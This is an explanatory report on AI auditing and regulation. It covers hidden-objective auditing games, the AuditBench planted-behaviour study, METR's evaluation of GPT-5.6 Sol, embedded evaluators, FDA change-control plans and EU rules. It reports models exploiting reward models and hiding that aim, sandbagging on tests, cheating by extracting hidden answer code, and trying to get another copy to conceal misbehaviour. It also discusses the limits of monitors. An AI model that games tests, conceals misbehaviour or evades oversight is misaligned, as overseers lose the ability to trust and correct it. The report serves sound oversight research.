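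*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box tests as the minimum for any informative audit, because they work on every kind of model and show how the system behaves in practice. An auditor who examined only Claude's weights in 2025 and 2026 would have missed the faults that Anthropic described in its two accounts, which were all in the software around the weights. Inside access is compatible with black-box testing, since an auditor who has the weights can send prompts too. How much more that auditor finds than one who can only send prompts is still an open question.

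### Four teams and a hidden aim

The best-known test is *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks and colleagues. They trained a model to exploit the mistakes of reward models, the programs that score answers during training. For example, it had learned that reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate, so it added chocolate to dishes where it didn't belong. The researchers also trained the model to conceal this aim, then asked four teams who knew nothing about it to investigate.

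Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues recount in *AuditBench* (2026) that three of the four teams found it. Those three had the weights and the training data, while the fourth could only send prompts. The teams' methods included prompts designed to make the model reveal it by mistake, searches of the training data, and a sparse autoencoder, which is a tool for reading a model's internal activity. The result fits Casper and colleagues' argument, but it comes from only one model and four teams. It also doesn't show whether the weights or the data helped more, because every successful team had both.

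The training data was probably more helpful here than it would be for a commercial model. Marks's team had taught the model about the reward models' mistakes with documents that described them, so anyone who found those documents had much of the answer. OpenAI had no such documents when it looked for the source of its models' goblins.

Sheshadri and colleagues mention a second game from 2025, in which auditors with black-box access failed to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests.

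### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

People who have learned the answer can't play such a game again, so Sheshadri's team replaced them with an AI agent, which can start afresh as often as needed. The team planted 14 behaviours in copies of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. One copy flattered every user, one subtly favoured Russia's interests when it discussed policy, and one gave only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic. The team made 56 models in all, planting each behaviour with either example conversations or documents describing it, and using one of two methods to train the model not to confess.

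The investigating agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. It could always chat with the model it was investigating, and in most runs it also had one extra tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each tool.

Some of the tools let the agent prompt the model in unusual ways. The agent could choose the first words of the model's answer, have the model write the user's next message, or give it plain text to continue, without a conversation format. In the "assisted" versions, a second AI model wrote many varied prompts for the tool and returned all the results.

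| Tool added to ordinary chat | Runs in which the agent found the behaviour |
| --- | --- |
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, assisted | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, assisted | 53.2% |
| Choosing the answer's first words, assisted | 51.6% |
| The same three tools, unassisted | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri, an automatic testing program | 30.9% |
| Changing internal activity to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

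Inspectors can also use other tools, including sparse autoencoders, to examine the model's internal activity. As a language model processes each token, it produces long lists of numbers that are meaningless to a reader. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that rewrites such a list as a small number of active "features". Many features correspond to a recognisable subject, such as regulation or computer code, which people or other models can identify from the texts that activate the feature. Wang and colleagues used this method to find the "toxic persona" in GPT-4o.

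Sparse autoencoders clearly helped in one case, where a model expressed scepticism of AI regulation only when it discussed specific laws. With chat alone, the agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs. With a sparse autoencoder, it saw features about AI governance and criticism of government, asked more about those subjects, and succeeded in 8 runs. But it succeeded in 15 runs with each of two assisted prompting tools, and in 14 with another internal tool, an "activation oracle", which is a model trained to describe another model's internal activity in words.

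Overall, the tools that used internal activity did worse than the best prompting tools. They helped most on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training against confessing, they lowered the success rate by more than three percentage points.

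An extra tool can hurt the agent's investigation by giving it false leads. When the agent changed a model's internal activity to make it more honest, the model's output often included confessions to faults it didn't have, and the agent wasted time on them. The agent also sometimes failed to use good evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the test cases. The sparse autoencoder pointed to competitive programming, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. A more capable agent than Haiku 4.5 might do better, so the results reflect the agent's ability as much as the usefulness of the tools.

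### What the weights and the training data add

AuditBench is evidence that access to internal activity alone is not enough to make an audit much better. But it tests only part of Casper and colleagues' argument, because the agent could not retrain the models or use the weights to calculate which inputs would break them, and it never saw the training data.

The most successful prompting tools may have worked partly by recovering some of the models' training data. When asked to write the user's next message, the model that favoured Anthropic's researchers invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, like the users in its training examples. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies. It found the bias in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another, while none of the internal tools helped. Having the model continue plain text worked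 best on models that had learned from documents, which someone with the training data could have read directly. It succeeded 86.6% or 82.6% of the time on these models, depending on how Sheshadri's team had trained them not to confess.

"Black-box" is also a misleading name for some of these tools when they are used on a commercial service. A chat app formats each message as part of a conversation before the model receives it, so a customer who types half a sentence can't make the model continue it as plain text. An inspector would need the company's help to do that.

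Inspectors with access to a model's weights may learn more by comparing two versions of the model than by examining one. Sheshadri and colleagues cite an experiment in which an AI agent compared a model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning. The agent identified the subject of the training much more accurately than agents that could only send prompts. An inspector could use this method on an update whose training data the company won't share, but would need both the old and new weights.

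### What a clean result is worth

Planted behaviours may be easier to find than natural ones because a short round of fine-tuning on one subject changes a small part of the model's internal activity, often in a way researchers can read. A fault that developed over months of training may be spread more widely. But Sheshadri's team also made its planted behaviours harder to find by training the models not to confess to them. Nobody had trained GPT-4o to hide its flattery in April 2025, and users noticed it within days.

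The experiment also favoured the agent, which knew there was something to find and had ten guesses. All 56 models had a planted behaviour, so the results don't show how often the agent would have wrongly flagged a harmless one. An auditor that always reports ten suspicions and is usually wrong about nine of them would be of little use to a company.

On the hardest type of model, the success rate averaged 22.2% over all the tools. How much repeating the audit would help depends on how those successes are spread across the 14 behaviours. If every behaviour had a 22.2% chance of discovery in each run, ten independent runs would find a given behaviour 92% of the time. If the agent always found the same three behaviours and never found the other 11, the average would be nearly the same, but repeat audits would find nothing new. The real results varied by behaviour. With chat alone, the agent found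 a model's secret concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs but its habit of agreeing with mistaken users in only 17 of 64.

Interpretability tools also show only part of what happens inside a model. Sheshadri's team discarded many of the sparse autoencoder's readings because the features active at the same time had no common theme and were probably noise. Cryptographers have shown that, under standard assumptions, someone who trains a model can in some cases hide a behaviour from any feasible inspection.

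A hospital that hears that inspectors found no hidden aim in a model should therefore ask what access the inspectors had, which tools they used, and how often they find behaviours that someone has planted. Casper and colleagues similarly argued that an audit result is hard to interpret unless the auditors disclose their access and methods.

### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR is a nonprofit that evaluates leading AI models, mainly for the risk that they escape human control. For METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI provided API access to the final model and to a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safeguards. METR could also read the model's unedited written reasoning, which customers don't see, and OpenAI answered questions about its safety practices. METR did not mention having access to the model's weights.

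METR tried to measure the model's "time horizon", the length of software task that it completes half the time. Length here means how long the task would take a skilled person. But the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The result depended almost entirely on how METR counted the cheating:

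| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given (beyond the reliable range of the tests) |

METR considered none of these figures a robust measurement. It still concluded, based partly on other test scores that OpenAI had shared, that the model could not fully automate AI research.

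OpenAI also told METR about incidents inside the company, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. An outside tester would not have known about these. METR found the reports somewhat reassuring, because a company that notices and reports crude misbehaviour would probably notice worse. But it warned that it might worry more if it saw less misbehaviour from future models, since they might have learned to avoid detection. Inspectors would need deep access to the company's internal systems to tell whether a model was behaving better or hiding its misbehaviour, and a test before release doesn't give them that access.

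METR did the evaluation under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. METR understood informally that the staff would check only for confidential information, and says it didn't change its conclusions or tone because of their review. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". The public might never have found out about a blocked conclusion.

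### METR inside Anthropic

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model come too late and cover too little. A model can do damage inside the company long before release. The risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every place where staff use the model. And a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive their developers, might gain work from the embedded evaluations it recommends, but its first two points are hard to dispute.

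On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the aim is to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of the company's systems and the company's own. Six people got company equipment and a place to work, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto METR's reports (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require redactions.

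Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR examined Anthropic's rate of progress from August 12 to October 29, using the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on test results, computing power and staff numbers. It took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

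Readers can't check most of the reasoning behind this estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative for its conclusions. Anthropic said it didn't want confidential details to speed up its competitors' work, which is a legitimate reason given how much they could learn from such a report. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were unsure how to combine it. Other experts might interpret it differently, but they don't have access to it.

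METR's terms at Anthropic were still better than those it had at OpenAI in June. It could publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and explain whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Its report included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know how much to discount the report, which they could not know if a company could remove a conclusion without telling them.

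METR also used its access to disagree with Anthropic in public. Anthropic had set an early-warning threshold for the risk that its models would automate AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the models that existed on July 15 was low, but said that those models may already have crossed the threshold. Inspectors invited into a company's offices may become too friendly with its staff, and a published disagreement is some evidence that they have not. In May, METR (2026) had published two versions of its review of an earlier risk report, the second taking account of changes Anthropic planned to make.

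### OpenAI's embedded assessors

On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, the company whose sparse autoencoders Sheshadri's team had used. None of the four had published findings from these pilots by early December.

*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a pilot in which Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks on site from early December, reviewing OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour. Transluce will have access to a handful of models, at least one for internal use only, and to selected tests and many transcripts of earlier training and test runs. It describes this access as "not comparable" to an employee's. It can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI also approves the staff who take part, and Transluce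 accepts no payment.

The table compares this pilot with METR's two inspections:

| | METR on GPT-5.6 Sol | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Access | One model in two versions, its written reasoning, answers to questions | Employee-like, with internal data and interviews | A few models, selected tests, past transcripts |
| Company's control over publication | Approval of the whole text | Redaction of non-public information | Requests for redaction, and a ban on results about internal-only models |
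| What the inspector can disclose about the limits | METR published the terms | Whether redactions affected the findings | Requests that OpenAI refused, and whether restrictions affected the findings |

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious restriction, because Apollo Research and METR worry most about what such models do before release. Transluce will give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can act on them. But if Transluce finds that an unreleased model deceives its developers, the public may not hear about it.

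Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer inspection, in which six of its staff will spend four months looking for attempts by models to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. The staff will examine training, tests and use inside the company, within agreed limits that they can explain publicly.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September to match Anthropic's pledge of employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many AI safety researchers think the programme falls far short of this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that it doesn't meet Altman's promise, but welcomes the choice of assessors and points out that nobody was forcing OpenAI to do this. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot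 with a fuller assessment in early 2027, but haven't settled the details.

OpenAI also wants time to fix problems that assessors find before the assessors publish them, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. This is sensible for a security hole, because publishing it would help attackers. But if an assessor finds that a model gives dangerous advice about medicines, patients will keep receiving that advice while the company fixes the model. A short warning to customers, without technical details, would protect them in the meantime.

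These inspections deal mainly with whether AI could escape control or speed up its own development, so none of them would tell a hospital much about medical accuracy. The inspectors' access might let them discover that a company had weakened a filter or cut the reasoning in a product, but nobody has asked them to look for that.

### A wider proposal for audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a much broader kind of inspection. Auditors would examine a whole company, including its computers, its security and how it makes decisions about safety. They would cover deliberate misuse, theft of models or data, unintended behaviour such as giving false medical information, and social harms such as addiction to AI. Several of the authors work for organisations that carry out such assessments, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. They know the practical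 problems well, and their employers would benefit if companies adopted the plan.

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, so that readers can tell a light check from a thorough one. At level 1, which they call the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company. At level 2, their suggested near-term goal for the most advanced companies, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's word and look at the company as a whole. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At level 4, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important.

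Even an inspector with employee-like access, who can search the company's records, can't easily tell whether they are complete. Attestation or cryptographic proofs could help with part of this problem by confirming which model the company is running.

A company that pays its auditor can choose one that is easy to please, so Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships and wait before moving between auditing and the industry. They also recommend a separate body to check auditors, with the power to withdraw their accreditation. METR and Transluce avoid part of the problem by working without payment, but this would be hard to sustain if every large company needed regular audits.

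Inspectors need more than access and independence. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, told TechCrunch that evaluators also need expertise and tests that others can repeat. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that inspections may achieve little if the findings have little influence on the company's decisions. OpenAI's own testers had plenty of access in April 2025, and the company released the GPT-4o update despite their unease.

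### How long a finding lasts

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol covered only the original version, not the one that ordinary ChatGPT users got in August. METR concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research. That probably still holds, but for the August version it depends on OpenAI's judgement that the two versions have similar abilities.

Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding and that the finding lapse automatically when any of those assumptions no longer holds. METR's review of Anthropic's risk report similarly gives the date of the models it covers. Those models were already 113 days old when METR published the review on November 5.

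Findings go out of date at different speeds, so Brundage and colleagues would combine regular in-depth reviews with extra reviews after major changes and automatic monitoring of whatever changes fastest. Here is how this could work for four imaginary findings:

| Finding | What could make it out of date | How to keep it current |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inspectors found no hidden aim in the model | Further training | A new inspection of the changed weights |
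| A filter blocks most dangerous requests | A change to the filter, or a new kind of attack | Automatic tests every day |
| The company monitors all the AI agents its staff use | A new internal tool that bypasses the monitoring | A review when the company adds a tool |
| Safety staff can stop a release | New managers or new rules | A yearly review with interviews |

Unlike the automatic tests, inspections take a lot of time. If a company updated its model as often as DeepSeek updated deepseek-chat, about two new versions would appear during an assessment as long as Apollo Research's. Inspectors could not study each one from scratch, so they would have to decide which changes are small enough for earlier findings to still hold. That is hard because narrow training can have broad effects.

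METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers a period rather than a particular model release. It looks at how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used AI agents internally between February 16 and March 16, whichever models they were running. A report on a period is less likely to miss a change between two releases, but it can't cover what a company does after the period ends.

The hourly tests that Chauvin and colleagues developed could help inspectors decide when to return. An audit report could include a set of prompts and the inspected service's answers. A hospital could then repeat the prompts and, if the answers changed, ask the auditor whether the findings still apply. The cheapest of these tests don't work on services like GPT-6 Astra, so the companies behind such services would have to tell the auditor about each update.

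## Rules for AI systems that change after approval

When a company changes an approved product, regulators have to decide whether to review it again. Reviewing every change would slow down fixes for faults, but without further reviews, the approval would soon apply to a version that is no longer sold.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, lets a manufacturer get certain future changes approved along with the device. The European Union's rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, mostly let the developer judge when a change matters. The developer must keep records, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, can demand them.

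### Approving a change before it happens

US device rules assume that a device will stay largely the same after approval, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). A manufacturer generally has to apply again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This requirement suits a hip implant better than software that could improve with every batch of new scans. *AEGIS*, an article on governing medical AI, reports that manufacturers generally keep their AI models fixed after putting them on the market.

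In 2022 Congress gave a legal basis to an alternative, the predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer submits the plan with its device application. If FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can later make the changes in the plan without applying again. FDA finalised its guidance on plans for AI devices in December 2024, and the current version is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). The guidance isn't binding, but a manufacturer that departs from an authorised plan generally makes its device illegal to sell, and FDA can respond with a seizure or a court order.

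A plan has three parts. The first, the description of modifications, lists the manufacturer's intended changes. FDA recommends limiting the list to a small number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test, such as retraining the model on new data or making it work with more types of scanner. The device's intended use must stay the same. The manufacturer also states how often it expects to update the device, whether every hospital will get the same version, and whether software will make the changes automatically.

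The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it, release the update and inform users. It includes preset limits that the new version must meet. The test data must be separate from the training data and should generally come from different hospitals. FDA wants tests of the whole device, and a comparison of each new version with both the original and the latest one. The comparison with the original prevents small losses from adding up. Without it, a plan that let each update lose up to one percentage point of accuracy against the previous version could leave the device ten points worse after ten updates, without ever breaking the limit.

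In the impact assessment, the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change, then considers how the changes affect each other and what they do together. OpenAI's GPT-4o update shows why the combined effects matter. Each change looked beneficial when staff tested it alone, but the updated model flattered users. The manufacturer writes the assessment before making any of the changes, so the tests in the protocol still have to catch problems the assessment missed.

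### One update inside the plan and one outside it

The FDA's guidance uses imaginary devices as examples. One examines chest X-rays and moves those that may show a misplaced feeding tube up the radiologist's queue. The FDA leaves the accuracy figures blank, so the numbers here are invented.

The original version finds 88% of misplaced tubes (its sensitivity) and correctly identifies 90% of well-placed ones (its specificity). The plan lets the manufacturer retrain the model on new X-rays. The manufacturer must then test the retrained model on 1,000 X-rays with misplaced tubes and 1,000 with well-placed tubes, as judged by three radiologists. It may release the update only if the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity lies entirely above 88% and the interval for specificity does not go below 88%.

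| Update | Sensitivity (interval) | Specificity (interval) | What the manufacturer has to do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: retrained on new X-rays | 92% (90.3–93.7) | 90.5% (88.7–92.3) | Document the change and update the label; it can release the update |
| B: retrained on other X-rays | 94% (92.5–95.5) | 87% (84.9–89.1) | Record the failure and not release the update |
| C: same as A, but only one radiologist judged the test X-rays | 92% | 90.5% | Most likely apply to FDA again |
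| D: same as A, but also detects collapsed lungs | 92% | 90.5% | Apply to FDA again |

The plan covers Update A but doesn't mention collapsed lungs, so Update D is outside the plan no matter how well it detects them. FDA reaches the same conclusion in its own version of this example, where the new function is as accurate as the old one. FDA has not reviewed how the manufacturer would test that function or what could go wrong when radiologists rely on it.

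Limits set in advance mean little if the manufacturer can change how it measures them, which is why update C is treated more strictly than A even though the model is the same. In a similar example from FDA, the manufacturer of software that recommends ventilator settings had to use a different standard for the right answers. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025), the August 2025 guidance keeps this approach, so a listed change made exactly as the protocol requires needs no new application, but most departures from the protocol need one.

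At least one manufacturer has used a plan to improve its diagnostic software. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, which helps to diagnose a lung disease. The new version had to meet the same targets for sensitivity and specificity as the original, and do no worse than the previous version in subgroups of patients. No patient's data could be in both the training and test sets.

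### Few manufacturers have a plan

Most AI devices have no predetermined change control plan, though estimates of the share that do vary. *Use and public reporting of predetermined change control plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) examined 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Of these, 43, or 5.4%, had a plan, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). But *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports plans for 28 of 168 devices from 2024 alone, or 16.7%. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* counts 22 radiology devices with plans from 2025.

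These figures can't all be right if the researchers were counting the same thing, because 28 and 22 add up to more than 43. Poor records are one likely reason for the mismatch. In the radiology review, the FDA's public database did not match the agency's summaries of individual devices in 9 of 34 cases.

Dabek's team couldn't explain why so few manufacturers use plans, since both experienced and inexperienced manufacturers had obtained them. Plans are optional, and if a manufacturer withdraws a deficient plan, FDA may authorise the device without it. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, an article on a similar EU proposal, points to a more basic limit: a plan covers only changes that the manufacturer can foresee when it applies, and foreseeing them is often impossible for innovative AI.

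Dabek's team found that public documents included a list of modifications for 90% of these plans, a protocol for 83% and an impact assessment for 72%. About a quarter of the plans had no stated way of telling users about changes. Where there was one, it was usually a change to the label or instructions (70%), and only 30% of manufacturers promised to contact users directly. A radiologist who doesn't reread the instructions could easily miss an update.

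The radiology review gave the documents for 34 devices an average score of 5 out of 8, with some scoring zero. None of the public summaries described continuous monitoring or how far performance could drift before the manufacturer would retrain the model. The confidential plans may contain this information, but a hospital can't check. Hospitals can't rely on FDA's adverse event database to reveal drift either, because, as *AEGIS* explains, no one has to report a gradual decline.

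All this experience comes from software with narrow tasks. By June 2026 FDA had authorised about 1,450 AI devices, and the Congressional Research Service found no sign that any of them used generative AI, the kind that writes text or makes images. According to *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026), an FDA discussion paper suggests that manufacturers could rerun benchmarks after modifying a generative device.

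A plan for a medical chatbot would be much harder to write. A manufacturer can test everything the feeding-tube software does, but a chatbot answers questions on thousands of subjects, and training on one can change its answers on others. If the manufacturer rents its model from OpenAI, it also can't promise what OpenAI will change. It could build the device on a fixed snapshot, but it would need a plan for when OpenAI retires that snapshot, probably without knowing which model would replace it.

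### What the EU requires

The EU AI Act takes an approach much like the FDA's to systems it classes as high-risk, which include many medical ones. A "substantial modification" requires a new conformity assessment, the check a system must pass before sale. Changes that the provider defined and documented at the first assessment are exempt. But *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't specify how detailed the advance description must be, and that EU medical device law has no directly equivalent concept. A manufacturer could therefore face two different tests for the same update.

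General-purpose models come under separate rules, which have applied since August 2025. Under Article 53, a developer must keep up-to-date technical documentation on how it trained and tested its model, and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request. The developer must also tell companies that build the model into their own products what it can and can't do, and publish a summary of the training data. A hospital that builds a medicine checker on a company's API would therefore be fairly well informed about the model. A patient who asks ChatGPT about a medicine could learn from the public summary what kind of text OpenAI used for training, but would not learn from it that the model had recently changed.

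Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as large-scale cyberattacks or loss of control over the AI, and report serious incidents. The Code of Practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply, adds detail on updates. Signatories keep old versions of their documentation for ten years. For the most powerful models, they also send the AI Office a report explaining why the risks are acceptable. They must revise the report if its explanation may no longer hold, for example because further training, new tools or more computing power per answer has materially changed what the model can do. If the company makes the change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before release.

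The Code therefore covers more than the weights. But it addresses systemic risks, and many changes that trouble customers don't increase those risks. For example, halving the amount of reasoning a model does makes it worse at checking medicines but, if anything, less dangerous. Abraham and Bucknall also object that rules like these depend on words such as "material" and "substantial" without defining them clearly, so the developer has a lot of room to decide that a change doesn't count.

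Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to check such decisions. It can demand a developer's documentation and any further information it needs to judge compliance. If that isn't enough, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, with access through the API or by other means, including the source code. It can require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. It can also fine companies up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for withholding information or supplying false information. The Commission could use these powers to ask which version of a model a company served on a given day, which no customer can find out from a chat app. Because it has to protect trade secrets, the public might never learn the answer.

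### The one-third guide

Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties for the modified model if, as a rough guide, the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. When the original developer trains its own model further, the guidelines generally treat the result as the same model, so the developer updates its existing documentation instead of starting again.

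Computing power is a poor measure of how much a model's behaviour has changed, though it is easy to measure and a high threshold spares thousands of small companies that fine-tune a model for their own use. Suppose a developer trains a model on 10 trillion tokens. For a model of a given size, the computing power needed is roughly proportional to the amount of text, so a modification would reach the threshold at about 3.3 trillion tokens. If each of the 6,000 samples of insecure code that turned GPT-4o malicious was 500 tokens long, they would total about 3 million tokens, or about a millionth of the threshold.

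A new system prompt, a looser filter or a different routing rule requires no further training of the model, so this measure does not count it as a change. Abraham and Bucknall note that the guide is mainly about fine-tuning and that the EU's obligations apply mostly to the model, while people use the whole system around it.

### Three triggers for disclosure or new tests

Abraham and Bucknall propose to replace "material change" with three kinds of trigger, each with its own consequence:

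- **Capability:** the system's scores on a set of benchmarks move by more than a fixed amount, it refuses clearly more or fewer requests on a fixed safety test, or it gains a dangerous ability it didn't have. The company has to carry out a full new evaluation.
- **Drift:** the system's answers to a large set of prompts shift by more than a fixed amount, even though its name stays the same. The company has to update its documentation.
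- **Component:** the company changes the system prompt, a filter, the search system, routing, tools, the reasoning budget or the way the system splits text into tokens. The company has to record the change in a log and disclose it within a fixed time.

Applied to some of the changes since 2023, the triggers would probably have worked like this:

| Change | Trigger | Consequence |
| --- | --- | --- |
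| GPT-4 stopped writing "[yes]" in the requested form (2023) | Drift | New documentation |
| GPT-5 Instant handled conversations about psychosis and mania much better (October 2025) | Capability | Full evaluation |
| Anthropic limited Claude Code's text between tool calls to 25 words (2026) | Component | Log entry |
| OpenAI experimented with GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning budget (2026) | Component | Log entry |
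| Anthropic's serving software sometimes dropped Claude's most probable word (2025) | Perhaps drift | New documentation, if a test noticed |

The GPT-5 Instant update was an improvement, but a large change in how a model handles people in crisis deserves a full evaluation whether it makes the model better or worse. The last row shows a gap, because the code that chooses each word isn't on Abraham and Bucknall's list of components, and a fault that affects few answers might not change a drift score enough to trigger an evaluation.

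They expect companies to resist because the rules would cost money, expose them to more audits and limit their freedom to make changes quietly. The amount of work would vary greatly between the triggers. A log entry takes minutes, and OpenAI and Anthropic already publish some. A full evaluation can take weeks, and a company that discovers its model is giving dangerous advice about medicines should not have to wait that long to correct it. The rule would need an exception for urgent repairs, which companies could test afterwards. For components that change all the time, like GPT-5's original router, a log entry for every adjustment would be useless. It would make more sense to log the limits within which the router could change, much as the FDA suggests for devices that update themselves.

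Companies could also game the triggers. If they know the test prompts, they can keep the answers to those steady while the rest of the system changes. Abraham and Bucknall suggest changing the tests regularly or giving qualified outsiders secret ones, but admit that this would only reduce the problem. A company could also split one large change into several small ones, each below the threshold. FDA's approach to gradual decline, which is to compare each version with the last fully evaluated one as well as the one before it, would work here too.

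Choosing the thresholds is the hardest part. Abraham and Bucknall acknowledge that someone has to decide which behaviours matter and how much change is too much, but they don't propose figures. The FDA can base a limit on a clinical need, such as how many misplaced feeding tubes a hospital can tolerate missing. A general-purpose model has no single use on which to base a limit. For a hospital, a two-point fall in mathematics may not matter, but the same fall on drug interactions could injure patients. A low threshold would also produce false alarms by chance.

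The component trigger avoids most of these problems, since nobody needs a benchmark to determine whether a company has edited its system prompt. Of the triggers, it also adds the most to the EU's current rules, because it covers exactly the changes that the one-third guide misses. Its weakness is that outsiders can't easily tell whether a log is complete, which is one reason Abraham and Bucknall want legal protection for independent testers. A tester who has both a log and a drift test can check whether the log explains a detected change, and ask questions if it doesn't.

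Their proposal is meant for services that a company hosts itself. It would be hard to apply to published weights, which anyone can download and modify without telling the original developer.

### California, New York and Illinois

Three US states have passed laws on the most powerful models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a developer to publish a report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. The law doesn't set a threshold for substantial modification, but large developers have to explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide when a model has met it, so outsiders can at least compare a company's conduct with its own rule.

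California requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act gives large developers 72 hours, starting January 1, 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). California defines incidents narrowly, covering events such as catastrophic harm, or deaths and injuries after someone steals a model's weights. Neither the flattering version of GPT-4o nor Claude Code's lost reasoning would clearly have qualified.

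Illinois's SB 315 goes furthest on inspection. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits begin in 2028 and won't depend on an invitation, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI invited the assessors now working inside them.

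## Whether a partly opaque system can be ethically assured

Even with audits, safety reports and approval rules, a hospital or public office can see only part of the AI systems it uses. Whether it can still use them responsibly depends on what other evidence it has. American hospitals have faced this question since 2018, when they began using a commercial alarm for sepsis, a reaction to infection in which the organs start to fail.

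### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems sells the software that more than half of US hospitals use to keep patient records. Its Epic Sepsis Model calculates a risk score for each patient several times an hour and alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold the hospital has chosen. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model before outsiders had tested it adequately. In June 2021, Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of it covering 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients.

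The usual measure for such a model is the AUC (area under the curve). It is the chance that a patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than one who doesn't, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, but the researchers found 0.63. With the alert threshold set at 6, a value within Epic's recommended range, the results were:

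| Hospital stays | Alert | No alert | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |
| Total | 6,971 | 31,484 | 38,455 |

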